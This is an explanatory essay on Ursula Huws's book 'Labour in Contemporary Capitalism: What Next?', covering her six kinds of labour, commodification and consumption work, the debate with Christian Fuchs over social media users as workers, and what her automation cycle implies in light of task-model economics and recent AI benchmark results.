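# Ursula Huws's "Labour in Contemporary Capitalism: What Next?" (2019)

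## The book and the concepts it uses

*Labour in Contemporary Capitalism: What Next?* is a book by the Welsh political economist Ursula Huws about how work changes as capitalism develops. Palgrave Macmillan published the 188-page book in May 2019 in its series Dynamics of Virtual Work. Huws draws on Marx and feminist theory to examine paid and unpaid work together, asking who profits from each. She mainly argues that digital technology continues a process much older than computers, in which companies turn parts of life that people used to manage without buying anything into goods and services for sale. This process eliminates some jobs, creates others, and leaves customers doing many small tasks unpaid.

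### Huws and her earlier books

Huws, born in 1947, took a degree in art history and in the 1970s began studying how computers were changing office work. Her study *The New Homeworkers* (1984) examined white-collar work that new technology had moved from the office to the home. The University of Hertfordshire's list *Items where Author is "Huws, Ursula"* has 77 entries, including a 1985 report on the relocation of office work, a 2007 case study of British editorial jobs outsourced to India, and surveys of platform work (paid tasks allocated through a website or app) in 13 European countries. When *Labour in Contemporary Capitalism* appeared in 2019, she was professor of labour and globalisation at Hertfordshire Business School. She also directed a European research network on "virtual work", according to transform! europe's short profile *Ursula Huws*.

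Huws's earlier books *The Making of a Cybertariat* (2003) and *Labor in the Global Digital Economy* (2014) lead up to this one. "Cybertariat", a blend of "cyber" and "proletariat", is Huws's name for the workforce of the digital economy. Huws (2018), in *Eating us out of house and home*, describes both books as "collections of essays". Feng Chien-san (馮建三, 2021), in *評述《勞動在當代資本主義：下一章？》與「消費工作」*, a Chinese-language review of the 2019 book, judges that the book's content is not wholly new but that Huws rewrote and rearranged it on a larger scale to make a single work.

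The 2019 book overlaps with Huws's 2014 collection. *Ursula Huws. Labor in the Global Digital Economy* (Downey, 2015), a review of that collection, describes essays on creative labour and on the privatisation of state services, and the 2019 book has a chapter on each. Marx has become more central, however. Feng counts 14 mentions of him in the 2003 book, 79 in the 2014 collection and 96 in the 2019 book.

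### Contents and reception

The book has eight chapters. The outline below relies on Feng's summary and, for the fourth chapter, on the abstract by Huws.

1. *Introduction*: the muddle of terms in which people discuss the future of work, and the history of that muddle since the 1960s.
2. *Labour In and Out of Capitalism*: Marx's distinction between productive and unproductive labour, and Huws's own division of work into six kinds.
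3. *The Dynamics of Capitalist Development*: why capital has to expand, how companies create value along global supply chains, and how competition produces ever larger firms that then stifle competition.
4. *Combination, Inclusion and Exclusion: Contradictory Forces in Worker Organisation Under Capitalism*: why workers band together to bargain with employers, and how in doing so they leave others out, the so-called reserve army of labour.
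5. *Creative Work Under Capitalism*: the awkward position of people whose ideas companies need for new products and also want to own and control.
6. *Commodification of Public Services*: the growth of public provision after the Second World War and its partial return to private business since the 1980s.
7. *Commodification of Housework*: how bought goods and services took the place of household tasks, and the new unpaid tasks that came with the purchases.
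8. *What Next?*: social media, online platforms and the prospects for unions.

According to Feng, the book is organized so that chapters 3 and 4 deal with what stays the same under capitalism, and chapters 5 to 7 with what has recently changed.

Feng's 24-page review appeared in July 2021 in the Taiwanese journal *Mass Communication Research* (新聞學研究) and seems to be the only long review of the book. Feng, a professor of journalism at National Chengchi University, first discusses the chapters and then "consumption work", the unpaid tasks that customers must do to get what they buy, and raises some objections to the way Huws adapts Marx. Huws took the term "consumption work" from a 1976 article by Batya Weinbaum and Amy Bridges.

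In an endorsement on the publisher's page, Rohini Hensman, an independent scholar and activist, praises "a very useful typology of labour" and calls the book a must-read. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, and Hensman was likely to be sympathetic because she works on the same questions. In an essay on domestic labour, for example, Hensman (2021) finds it surprising that Marx never describes the production of labour-power, the capacity to work that employees sell.

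Dedicated reviews are otherwise scarce, and journals paid more attention to the 2014 collection. The university's research profile shows 79 citations in the Scopus database for Huws's *Logged labour*, a 2016 article on work organisation. *Ursula Huws*, a page on the aggregator Rankless, gives a total of 685 citations for 48 of her papers. Neither figure is a count for the book, so its influence on other scholars is hard to measure.

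### New labels and old alarms

In the introduction to *Labour in Contemporary Capitalism*, Huws compares an economic crisis to a low tide, which reveals how the rocks and pools have shifted under the water. She argues that after the crisis of 2007–2008, trends that had begun years earlier reached critical mass, and transnational corporations drew new groups of workers directly into their organisations. She thinks something has changed, but she objects to the vocabulary people have used to describe it.

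She makes the point by listing the terms, and apologises to the reader for the "thicket of quotation marks". Some writers rename the whole system "digital capitalism", "cognitive capitalism", "platform capitalism" or "surveillance capitalism". Others rename the economy a "gig economy", a "sharing economy" or an "attention economy". Writers also call the workers "the human cloud" or "liquid labour", and the work "click work", "crowd work", "digital labour" or "immaterial labour". Feng puts the total at 48 terms.

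Huws writes that such density "impedes clarity of thought and disconnects the current discourse from past scholarship". If people think the gig economy is new, they see no reason to read earlier research on casual work, homeworking or outsourcing.

Huws traces this habit backwards from the 1990s, when the economy was called "weightless" or simply "new", its workers were called "digital nomads" and "symbolic analysts", and commentators announced the "death of distance". The dot-com bubble then burst, and by November 2000 most internet stocks had lost 75% of their value, an estimated $1.755 trillion in all. The management consultant Peter Drucker was already using "knowledge worker" in 1966, and the sociologist Alain Touraine coined "post-industrial society" in 1969.

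Huws treats the BBC's 1978 documentary about the silicon chip, *Now the Chips Are Down*, as a turning point in British attitudes. Newspapers followed it with scare stories about computers destroying millions of jobs, which she finds "remarkably similar" to those about robots in the 2010s. The hopes were similar too. Some writers in the 1970s expected automation to shorten the working week and free people for creative labour, while others warned of mass unemployment.

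The resemblance between the headlines shows that confident forecasts of the end of work are a poor guide by themselves, because people have made them before. But it doesn't prove that the later alarm was false, since a prediction may fail in 1978 and come true forty or fifty years later if the machines are different enough. The publisher's promise that the book "debunks myths" about artificial intelligence therefore needs more support than this parallel. Huws offers a mechanism, the constant creation of new things to sell and of new jobs in making and selling them.

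The case against new labels also has limits. "Platform" names a real type of company, one that matches workers with customers through a website, and Huws uses the word in her own research. She also coins terms herself, such as "cybertariat", and the titles of her articles include "logged labour" and "iCapitalism". The 2019 book, though, makes its argument mostly in old terms.

### Commodities in and out of the market

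Huws uses "commodity" to mean a standard product or service that a company sells for profit, such as a packet of disposable nappies. Commodification is the process of turning an activity or a thing into a commodity. Her clearest example is clothes, which people once had made by a tailor and now buy ready-made.

*The Hassle of Housework* (Huws, 2019), an open-access companion article to the book, explains how households come to rely on bought goods. A manufacturer divides production into separate tasks, puts them under central control and brings in machinery. Once sales have covered the initial outlay on design and machines, each further item costs far less than one made by hand. Households then have a reason to buy what they used to make. Because buying takes cash, they depend more on paid work, which leaves them less time to make things, so they buy more.

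Not every payment counts as commodification in this strict sense. A neighbour who babysits for cash is selling a service, but no company profits from it and the arrangement isn't standardised. Babysitting becomes commodified when a company supplies the babysitter through an app, sets standard terms and collects a fee.

Decommodification is the opposite process, which takes a good or service out of the market, for instance by making it a public right. Huws cites the sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen for the term, which he used in 1990 for social entitlements that protect citizens from depending on the market. An everyday example in Britain is a visit to the doctor, which is free for the patient. In *Decommodification in the twenty-first century*, Huws (2021) traces that arrangement partly to a mutual society of miners and steelworkers in the Welsh town of Tredegar. The society employed its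 own medical staff and by the mid-1940s was caring for 95% of the town's population. It became one of the main inspirations for Aneurin Bevan, the minister who set up the National Health Service.

Huws stretches the term "decommodification" somewhat. In the same essay, she applies it to the nationalisation of coal, steel and the railways, yet households still had to pay for coal after the state took over the mines in 1947. Nationalisation removed the private owner's profit without giving people a right to the product, and this distinction is helpful when reading her on public services.

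Recommodification returns such a service to the market, either by selling it outright or by outsourcing it, which means that a public body pays a company to do the work. A cleaner may mop the same hospital ward as before, but now for a contractor that makes money on each shift. In *The Hassle of Housework*, Huws cites an estimate that outsourced public services made up nearly 6% of the British economy by 2008 and employed over 1.2 million people. Her 2021 essay cites an Institute for Government figure that more than a third of British public spending went to outside suppliers by 2017. This second figure is a loose measure of recommodification because it includes goods and building works, many of which governments have always bought from companies.

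The savings are also open to doubt. Feng cites the book's calculation that contracts for hospital cleaning and waste disposal saved the government £124 million but cost it £250 million. Huws also thinks the change of employer alters the work. In the companion article, she describes how a carer's wish to help the person in front of her conflicts with the company's demand that she meet performance targets.

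### Surplus value and productive labour

For Huws, it matters whether a company or a hospital trust employs a cleaner because of surplus value. In Marx's theory, this is the value that workers produce beyond what they are paid, which the employer keeps. Suppose a worker in a sandwich shop earns £100 for an eight-hour day and adds £160 to the value of the bread and fillings, after rent and other costs. The £60 difference is surplus value. She covers her own wage in five hours and works the other three for the owner.

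The theory behind this holds that labour is the source of value. Mainstream economists began to abandon it in the 1870s and came to explain prices by what buyers want and are willing to pay. Feng notes that many Marxists have given it up too, and that Huws keeps the concept of surplus value but drops the prediction Marx attached to it, that a falling rate of profit would eventually bring capitalism down. Readers who reject the theory can still use much of her analysis, because whether anyone gets paid for a task, and whether a firm makes money from it, are questions of fact that don't depend on where value comes from.

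Marx also used surplus value to define productive labour. Under capitalism, productive labour is wage labour that produces surplus value, and all other labour is unproductive, however useful or skilled. In *Theories of Productive and Unproductive Labour*, Marx found this definition mixed together with another in Adam Smith's work, and kept this one. By the other definition, Smith had counted the work of clergymen, lawyers, doctors and musicians as unproductive because it perishes as it is performed and leaves nothing to sell.

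Marx illustrates the difference between productive and unproductive labour with a singer, in a passage that, as Feng points out, Huws quotes in both her 2014 and 2019 books. A woman who sings like a bird, for pleasure, is an unproductive worker. If an entrepreneur hires her to sing in order to make money, she becomes a productive one, even if the song and audience are the same, because the entrepreneur keeps part of what her singing earns. By the same rule, a surgeon who is unproductive in a public hospital becomes productive when working in a private clinic.

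Marx called work "unproductive" if it yields no surplus value for a company. He did not mean this as an insult, but it is an unfortunate word for people who nurse the sick or bring up children. Huws prefers "reproductive", arguing that such work still produces value for society in general. The term covers work in both public hospitals and family kitchens, so separating the two requires a further distinction between paid and unpaid work.

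## Six kinds of labour and the line between paid and unpaid work

Huws sorts work by whether it is paid and whether it produces surplus value. She then divides paid work by type of employer, which gives six kinds of labour. The table follows *The Hassle of Housework*, and the table in *Labour in Contemporary Capitalism*, as Feng presents it, has the same six rows.

| Kind of labour | What it covers | Paid? | Produces surplus value? |
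|---|---|---|---|
| Subsistence labour | Work outside the market for one's household or community | No | No |
| Servant labour | Work done directly for an individual or household | Yes | No |
| Capitalist service labour | Work for a company that sells services for profit | Yes | Yes |
| Public service labour | Work for the state or a non-profit body that provides services for their usefulness | Yes | No |
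| Capitalist production labour | Work for a company that makes goods for profit | Yes | Yes |
| Consumption work | Tasks that customers must do to obtain goods and services | No | Indirectly, by making paid workers more productive |

The table classifies labour rather than workers, so one person can do several kinds. A nurse in a public hospital who cooks dinner for her family and then books a train ticket online has done three kinds in a day. Huws points out that most people do both unpaid kinds daily, and at least one of the others at some stage of their lives. She also warns against inferring social classes from the table, since members of one household may do different kinds of work.

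Huws's earlier version, in *The Underpinnings of Class in the Digital Age* (2014), had only four kinds of labour. One paid kind covered servants and public employees, and the other covered all paid work for profit-making companies. The two unpaid kinds were housework and consumption work. Separating servants from public employees helps because a government can outsource a state nursery but not a family's nanny.

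### One nappy, six kinds of labour

Huws illustrates the scheme with a baby's nappy. A parent who changes it does subsistence labour, and a nanny the parents employ does servant labour. In a private nursery the same task is capitalist service labour, and in a state nursery it is public service labour. Workers in the nappy factory do capitalist production labour. The parent who scans the packet at a self-service till and carries it home does consumption work.

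Work moves between these kinds of labour when circumstances change. If spending cuts close the state nursery, parents or grandparents take over, and public service labour becomes subsistence labour. If a mother finds a job, her subsistence labour becomes servant labour when she hires a nanny, or capitalist service labour when she uses a private nursery. If she is too busy to shop and orders a delivery through an app, she turns some consumption work into capitalist service labour. Switching to washable nappies means less factory work and less shopping, but more laundry at home.

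Official statistics leave out unpaid work. When a publicly funded nursery closes and grandparents take over the childcare, the statistics show fewer jobs and lower public spending, but not the grandparents' hours.

### How companies pass work to customers

Weinbaum and Bridges used the term "consumption work" in 1976 to mean housework. A wage buys food and clothes, but somebody, usually a woman, still has to do the shopping, cooking and washing without pay. Huws narrowed the term to tasks that companies have transferred from paid staff to customers.

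Work moves from paid employees to unpaid customers in stages. Managers first break a job into small standard steps so that employees can do it faster. Once the steps are simple enough, a customer can do some of them with a machine, a website or a sheet of instructions. The company then needs fewer paid hours for each sale.

Standard parts let buyers assemble flat-pack furniture themselves. Shop customers got used to weighing their own vegetables from the 1960s, and now they also operate the till. Online booking hardly changes the work itself. A traveller who phones a call centre gives the dates to an employee, who is paid to type them in, while a traveller who uses the website does the same typing unpaid.

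In her 2018 article, Huws adds that customers lose some freedom along with their time. They have to remember passwords and enter information in the company's format, so a discipline that managers devised for paid staff now extends to people who aren't on the payroll.

It isn't clear how much time all this takes. Huws complained in her 2003 book that hardly anyone had studied the question, and she doesn't measure it in "Labour in Contemporary Capitalism" either. Customers also get something in return, such as a lower price, or ten minutes on a website instead of a trip to the travel agent. An estimate of the burden would have to subtract the time they save.

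Some Marxists also deny that consumption work creates value for the company. In *Marxism 2.0*, a review of Huws's 2014 collection, Rose (2017) argues that Ikea's involvement ends once the customer has paid. It makes no difference to the company whether she assembles the shelves in one hour or three, or never does. Ikea has made the product cheaper by leaving out the assembly, and the customer makes something useful only to herself.

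This objection applies better to flat-packs than to self-service tills, where the shop can't complete the sale until the customer has scanned the goods. Still, it counts against Huws's 2014 proposal to class all such tasks as productive. In the 2019 table, she claims only that they raise the productivity of paid workers, which is easier to defend.

In 2017, Ikea bought TaskRabbit, a platform that matches customers with people who do odd jobs. Flat-pack assembly is one of its most popular tasks. Ikea had already left assembly to the buyer, and now it could also earn money when the buyer paid someone else to do it. Huws describes this as a chance to charge customers twice for a single purchase. That is a little unfair, because the price of a flat-pack doesn't include assembly and nobody has to hire help. Her inference that customers find the work unwelcome is more convincing, at least for those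 who pay to avoid it.

### The household time squeeze

Ready meals, appliances and hired cleaning add to the same cycle as other bought goods, because households need more paid work to afford them and so have less time. Huws thinks saving money doesn't solve the problem, because the cheapest option is often self-service, which also takes time. In a passage of the book that Feng quotes, Huws adds that the shortage of time causes more conflict over who does what at home.

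The loop is not inevitable. A purchase leaves the buyer with less time only if it saves fewer hours than she must work to pay for it. Suppose a washing machine costs £360 and its buyer earns £12 an hour after tax. She works 30 hours to pay for it, and if it saves her three hours a week, she recovers that time in ten weeks. A cleaner who charges as much per hour as the customer earns, and works no faster, saves the customer no time overall. This is why, as Huws notes, few people can afford services at wages equal to their own, and why machines replace so many of those services.

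The figures on housework are mixed. Feng cites Huws's 2003 book for the estimate that British households spent 60 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and 70 hours in the 1970s, despite new appliances. But Huws's article *The Hassle of Housework* cites Evrim Altintas and Oriel Sullivan's finding that the gap in housework time between American women and men shrank from 195 minutes in 1965 to 65 minutes in 2010, with women doing 105 minutes less and men only 24 minutes more. The article gives these figures as minutes per week, but they are almost certainly per day, since a weekly gap of 195 minutes would have been less than half an hour a day.

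If so, American women gained an hour and three-quarters a day, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that commodification saves people time and then takes it back. Huws replies that such figures leave out the paid labour that households buy, as cleaning or convenience food. That explains where the work went, but the women still stopped doing it. The loop could still hold if consumption work or paid work took up the time they saved, but these figures don't show whether it did.

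Women still do more housework than men everywhere. Huws cites OECD figures from 2014 that put the ratio of women's hours to men's at 10.25 in Pakistan, 1.85 in Britain, 1.61 in the United States and 1.49 in Sweden. Feng cites an estimate that wives in Britain did 12 more days of housework a year than their husbands at the end of the 2010s.

### Three feminist remedies

Feminists have proposed several ways out, and Huws considers each of them insufficient by itself.

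The oldest is public provision. The Russian revolutionary Alexandra Kollontai wanted the state to run restaurants, laundries and clothes-mending centres, and socialist feminists in the 1970s campaigned for public laundries and childcare. Huws sees two weaknesses. Households may buy a product instead of using the service, as they did when washing machines made public laundries less necessary. A later government may also privatise or outsource the service, and campaigners then spend their energy resisting cuts.

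Other feminists, including Mariarosa Dalla Costa, Selma James and Silvia Federici, demanded wages for housework. Huws accepts that a modern version, a basic income for everyone, could help low earners and families with children. But without good public services, people would spend the money on more market goods and services, and the loop would continue.

A third hope was that technology would do away with domestic labour. H. G. Wells imagined this in 1905, and the Electrical Association for Women, founded in 1924, promoted appliances. Huws objects that somebody still has to choose, buy, operate and maintain the machine. She also thinks companies will not design technology to eliminate drudgery as long as they develop it for profit.

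Her own proposal combines public services, a basic income and technologies that households and communities help to design. It is weaker than her criticisms, because a later government could still privatise the services and she doesn't say how households would help design a washing machine. In arguing against machines, she also underrates them if they account for even part of the 105 minutes.

### Are social media users workers?

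If typing an address into a shop's website is unpaid consumption work for the shop, is posting on Facebook unpaid work for Facebook? The media theorist Christian Fuchs says it is. He builds on Dallas Smythe, who argued in 1977 that commercial broadcasters sell their audiences' attention to advertisers and that audiences work unpaid to produce that attention.

In *Social Media, Big Data, and Critical Marketing* (2026), Fuchs explains that paid employees build a platform, which the company gives away. Users then produce attention and data on it, which the company sells to advertisers. Since users receive no wage, Fuchs counts all their time online as surplus labour. He compares them to people who do housework and argues that if only wage-earners could be exploited, housewives and slaves would not be exploited either.

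Fuchs (2015), in *Against Divisiveness*, names Huws among his opponents and quantifies exploitation at Facebook. He estimates that users spent 98.8 billion hours on the site in 2012, while its 4,619 employees worked about 9.9 million hours. Because wages came to 11% of revenue, he counts 11% of the employees' hours as paid and all other hours, including the users', as unpaid. This gives 90,973 unpaid hours for each paid one.

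The calculation assumes that every hour of scrolling is labour, which is what Fuchs needs to prove. His own data also give a far less dramatic result. Facebook's revenue of $5.09 billion works out at $4.80 per user for 93 hours on the site, or about five cents an hour.

Huws explains the profits of Google and Facebook as rent. Her 2014 essay distinguishes three sources of profit: rent, trade and the production of commodities by paid workers. A market trader pays more for a stall where many customers pass, and the owner of a roadside plot can rent out space for a billboard. Google and Facebook likewise charge advertisers for a busy spot, although they know much more about the passers-by. The advertisers pay out of the surplus value that workers produced when they made the advertised goods.

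Huws accepts that some social media use is work. She classes keeping a family in touch, online or offline, as subsistence labour, but denies that it produces surplus value for the platform. Someone who passes a billboard on the way to visit a sick grandmother is likewise not working for the billboard's owner. Form-filling is different because it replaces a task an employee used to do.

In *The Digital Labour Theory of Value and Karl Marx* (2015), Fuchs argues that Facebook is not a landlord because it would have nothing to sell if its users left, whereas land and paintings can earn rent without anyone's labour. Advertisers can also resell the space they buy, which a tenant can't do with a rented flat. Fuchs compares users to transport workers, whom Marx counted as productive, because users carry advertisers' promises to potential customers, who are the users themselves.

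The first reason is the strongest, but it isn't sufficient. Rents on Oxford Street would also collapse if shoppers stayed away, yet shopping there isn't labour for the landlord. The point about resale is weak, since businesses often sublet premises. The transport comparison is too broad, because it would also count anyone who reads a billboard as a transport worker.

Rent is only part of the explanation. Facebook's paid engineers constantly improve the site and its targeting, and by Huws's own table they produce surplus value. That justifies looking at the employees, but not counting a billion users as workers.

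Nicholas Garnham, a founder of the study of media economics in Britain, sided with the rent theory. Feng reports that in a 2016 review of Fuchs's book on digital labour, Garnham called the refusal to consider rent a big mistake. Garnham knew Fuchs's position well, as the two had published a long conversation about the field two years earlier, *Revisiting the Political Economy of Communication* (Garnham and Fuchs 2014).

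Huws thinks the dispute matters because it affects what workers can do about exploitation. Employees can stop production by withdrawing their labour, and they have a reason to bargain because they live on their wages. Users need another income to live on. She argues that treating everyone online as one exploited "multitude" hides who has the power to challenge a company.

Fuchs draws the opposite conclusion from a thought experiment. If Facebook's staff went on strike, the site could keep selling advertisements for a while, but if its users left, it would have no new data to sell and nobody to look at the advertisements. He is right that users have power, but it is the power of a boycott, which customers can use against any shop without being its employees. Huws also allows for this kind of pressure and mentions the Clean Clothes Campaign, in which consumers petition and boycott on behalf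 of garment workers.

### Feng's objections to "reproductive"

Feng agrees with Huws about social media but raises two objections to her vocabulary. The first is that she replaces Marx's "unproductive" with "reproductive". Huws calls the resulting distinction "slightly different" from his. Feng thinks the change is larger, because the new word no longer implies that such workers live on value others have created.

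Feng illustrates the claim with two strikes that the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman compares. When 7,000 refuse collectors stopped work in New York in 1968, the mayor declared an emergency after two days and gave in on the ninth day. Ireland's bank staff went on strike for half a year in 1970, and the economy kept growing. Bregman concludes that some jobs create wealth while others only move it around.

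The example doesn't help Feng's case. New York's refuse collectors worked for the city, so they were unproductive in Marx's sense, even though the city badly needed them. The strikes show that work can be useful without producing surplus value, which is a good reason to avoid a word that confuses the two.

Feng's conclusion is still right, but for a different reason. Some of the Marxists in Feng's review class finance and advertising as unproductive because they circulate wealth without adding to it. In Huws's table, anyone who works for a company that sells services for profit produces surplus value, including a bank clerk or an advertising copywriter. Huws has therefore moved the line between productive and unproductive labour as well as renamed one side of it.

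Feng's second objection is that the choice of word is an ethical judgement. Feng accepts that Huws has a good motive for dropping "unproductive", but fears that avoiding the word also avoids the question of which work is worth doing. Fuchs, like Huws, dislikes the word, and in *Against Divisiveness* he calls it a slur. He points to the Soviet Union, where the national accounts left out services, education and housework as unproductive, and jobs done mostly by women paid less.

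The objection is fair, because "reproductive" isn't neutral either. Huws's table classes all public service labour as producing social value. *The Hassle of Housework* describes British job centres where staff had targets for stopping claimants' benefits, a practice Huws calls harmful. By her classification, staff who met those targets were doing reproductive labour, just as nurses do.

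## Automation, new commodities and new jobs

Huws's account of automation explains what moves work between the kinds in her table, and why she doesn't expect machines to make paid jobs run out. She gave the clearest short version in a 2017 post for LSE Business Review. Combining that post with *The Hassle of Housework* and Feng's summary of chapter 3 gives a cycle of five steps.

1. Managers break a job into standard steps.
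2. Machines or cheaper workers take over those steps, starting where labour is expensive because skills are scarce or workers are well organised. Skilled printers and car workers were early targets.
3. The first company to automate makes a large profit. Rivals then buy the same machines, prices fall and the advantage disappears.
4. Companies look for something new to sell, often in parts of life that the market hasn't reached.
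5. Making, selling and repairing the new products employs people, and managers start to standardise their jobs too.

Suppose printers sell leaflets at £10 a box and spend £9 making each box, mostly on wages. One printer buys a machine that cuts the cost to £6, which raises its profit from £1 a box to £4. Once all the printers own the machine, competition pushes the price down to about £7 and the profit back to about £1. To earn more, a printer then needs a newer machine or a different product.

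This is why Huws calls it "fanciful" to imagine filling the world's factories with robots and leaving them to run. She thinks no company could make money that way for long. She expects large new industries to build the robots and replace them when they become obsolete. She also expects new service jobs in designing and maintaining robots and in dealing with side effects such as cybercrime. Further commodities could come from plant DNA, outer space, or people's need for entertainment, company and health. Her main doubt is whether the planet can sustain them.

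The third step fits awkwardly with another claim in chapter 3, that competition produces firms so large that they stifle competition. A company whose rivals can't copy its machines can keep its prices high and has less reason to look for new products.

### What she claims about AI

In the 2017 post, Huws lists AI alongside drones, 3D printers and driverless cars, and treats it as the latest in a series of labour-saving technologies. Her claim is about total employment. Against the forecasts of mass unemployment, she cites the British figures for January 2017, when unemployment was 4.7% and the employment rate was at a record 74.6%. She doesn't argue that AI is weak or that any occupation is safe from it, and she doesn't promise that displaced workers will find new jobs. In earlier waves, she writes, livelihoods were "irrevocably damaged", because the new jobs went to other people in other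 places.

Marx held a similar view. Liu writes in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?* that Marx did not believe high technological unemployment was possible under capitalism, even with very advanced machines.

The historical record supports their view so far. Farming employed about 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000, according to Quartz (2026), and the farmers' descendants found work in factories, offices and shops. A speaker on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast (2024) cites an MIT study finding that more than 60% of the jobs people did in 2018 had not existed in 1940.

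But the first four steps of the cycle show only that companies will keep looking for things to sell. The further claim that companies will need people to make those things rests on experience with earlier machines.

### Creative work

New products start as somebody's idea, so the cycle depends on creative workers, whom companies find hard to manage. Feng reports that chapter 5 compares creative labour to the spark that starts an engine (pp. 78–79). Companies have to give designers, writers and programmers the freedom and money to try things that may fail. They also want to own whatever succeeds, and intellectual property law helps them by making others pay to use ideas that anyone could otherwise share.

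The two aims conflict. A games studio that makes its designers follow a strict template will get few new ideas from them, but if it leaves them alone, they may work on ideas it can't sell or quit to set up a rival. Huws asks, without predicting the answer, how young people entering these jobs will respond (pp. 105–106). They might cooperate and speed up commodification, with its waste and environmental damage. They might become cynical and only half accept the situation, or they might take their energy and idealism elsewhere and help to plan a different kind of economy.

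Creative workers have some power in this arrangement as long as companies can't get ideas elsewhere, but generative AI gives companies another source. A company that wants fifty sketches for a cereal box can now get them from a model in minutes, without the risk that a designer will leave to found a competitor. The sketches may not be very original, but much paid creative work consists of variations on a client's brief.

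### Public services

Companies can also find new things to sell by taking over work that the state does. *Crisis as Capitalist Opportunity* (Huws, 2011) calls this "secondary primitive accumulation". Primitive accumulation is Marx's term for capital's seizure of resources from outside the capitalist economy. Huws uses "primary" for new commodities made from nature or unpaid activities, and "secondary" for those made from public services such as education and health care.

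In an interview about the essay, Huws and Lewis describe how managers outsource work in stages. Managers first write down what experienced staff know and turn it into fixed procedures. They can then judge the work by countable results, such as the number of hip replacements or care-home visits, which lets them hand it to an outside company. That company may move the work abroad or bring in migrant workers.

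At first the contractor still needs the transferred staff, because nobody has yet put the answers to the ten most common questions into a database that a casual worker can read from. British law protects the pay and conditions of staff who move to a new employer. But Huws points out that the law's drafters had a single change of employer in mind, whereas outsourcing contracts come up for renewal about every five years, and conditions can get worse each time.

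Public services support the fourth step of the cycle better than the fifth. When a hospital outsources its cleaning, a company gains a new source of profit, but the cleaning jobs already existed, and the contractor may even employ fewer people. Capital can therefore expand without adding jobs, which is a problem for an argument that relies on expansion to replace jobs lost to automation.

The figures that Feng cites from pp. 110–111 for hospital contracts, £124 million saved against £250 million in costs, actually come from a 1995 study of local councils. Karen Escott and Dexter Whitfield carried it out for the Equal Opportunities Commission, and Clement reported on it at the time for *The Independent* in *Tendering policy has cost £126m*. The study covered building cleaning, school catering, refuse collection and leisure management, not hospitals, so either the book or Feng's summary seems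 to have misdescribed the source.

The £250 million was the tax the government lost and the extra social security it paid, largely because workers earned less, not the price of the contracts. Clement reports that basic rates for the lowest paid fell from about £3.80 to £2.80 an hour. A cleaner working 30 hours a week would have lost £30 a week. The council or contractor would have saved that money, while the Treasury would have collected less tax from her and might have had to top up her income.

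The councils saved money, but central government lost twice as much. The Centre for Public Services' *Calculation of the National Costs and Savings of Compulsory Competitive Tendering* (1995) explains the model of income and spending flows that the researchers used to work this out. The result covers more than outsourcing, because the law made councils put services out to tender, and their own departments could bid and often won. The study is good evidence that cheap contracts can move costs to another part of the state, but it doesn't show that private contractors are less efficient.

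### The missing account of finance

Huws's book seems to say little about financialisation, the growing role of financial markets, motives and incomes in the economy. Neither the chapter titles in its catalogue entry nor Feng's summary of its argument mentions the topic.

The neglect looks deliberate, since Huws complains in the interview that the British left blamed the 2008 crisis on banks and paid too little attention to companies that produce goods and services. She adds that banks and these companies are hard to separate, because multinationals now shift profits between tax havens and behave "increasingly like banks".

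Huws herself observes that around 2006–2007, mergers and acquisitions reached record levels while investment in new production fell. If profits can go into takeovers, property or shares, the search for profit doesn't always lead to new commodities, let alone new jobs.

### The task model

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2019) give a more precise version of the cycle in *Automation and New Tasks*. They treat production as a set of tasks that firms assign to people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect, and new tasks that people do better bring labour back in, the reinstatement effect. Automation also makes products cheaper, which can raise demand for the workers who do the remaining tasks.

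A firm's total wages equal the value it adds multiplied by labour's share of that value. Suppose a firm adds £1,000 of value and pays 60% of it, or £600, in wages. It then automates some tasks, which raises its value added to £1,100 but cuts labour's share to 50%. Total wages fall to £550, so the workers as a group are worse off even though the firm is more productive. If new tasks then raise labour's share to 55%, wages recover to £605.

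Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects for the United States from industry data.

| Average change per year | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour demand, from displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Labour demand, from reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Total wages per head of population | +2.5% | +1.33% |

In the first period, displacement and reinstatement cancelled out, and wages rose with productivity at a rate that would double them in 28 years. In the second, displacement was twice as strong as reinstatement, and wages would take 53 years to double. NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* adds that wages per head have hardly grown since 2000. Similarly, Feng cites OECD figures showing that the share of wages in the American economy fell from 63.5% in 1970 to 57.7% in 2015.

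These results support Huws's view that capitalism keeps creating new work, but they also show that in the thirty years before generative AI it created too little to make up for automation. The term "creative destruction", which she takes from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, does not specify whether more work is created or destroyed.

Her table does point to the shifting of work to customers, which the model leaves out. When a supermarket installs self-service tills, its wages fall relative to its sales. The economists' method would count this as automation, even though customers now do part of the cashier's job.

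### Why new work needs people

Acemoglu and Restrepo define new tasks as ones in which "labor has a comparative advantage". Huws doesn't state this condition, but the last step of her cycle depends on it. If a company invents a new service that a machine can provide as well as a person and more cheaply, the company gains a product without hiring anyone to provide it.

A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs one, because her time is worth more in court. Comparative advantage could likewise let people keep some jobs even if AI did everything better, provided computing power were scarce enough to be worth saving for other tasks. But their pay would fall. If an AI agent writes a report for £5, no client will pay a person £100 for one that is no better.

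Earlier machines each did only a few things. A power loom couldn't sell cloth or do the accounts, so the new work it created went to people. Managers needed years to standardise that work, and engineers needed more years to build machines for it. A general-purpose AI system could take on a new task as soon as a company thinks of it.

Companies also choose what kind of technology to develop. In *Envisioning the Future of Work* (2026), Spencer reports Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's view that AI has so far tended to replace and monitor workers, sometimes with little gain in productivity. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to redirect it towards tools that help workers, which implies they don't expect the market to create enough new tasks by itself.

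### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most direct test of the condition is whether AI can do jobs that clients pay people to do. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the same index.

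People therefore still did better than AI on about three in five of these projects in November 2026, down from 39 in 40. The index covers only work that people can deliver through a computer, which is the "virtual work" Huws has studied since the 1970s. Much of this work is fairly new. If AI continues to improve at anything like this rate, displaced workers will soon be unable to rely on new tasks of this kind for jobs.

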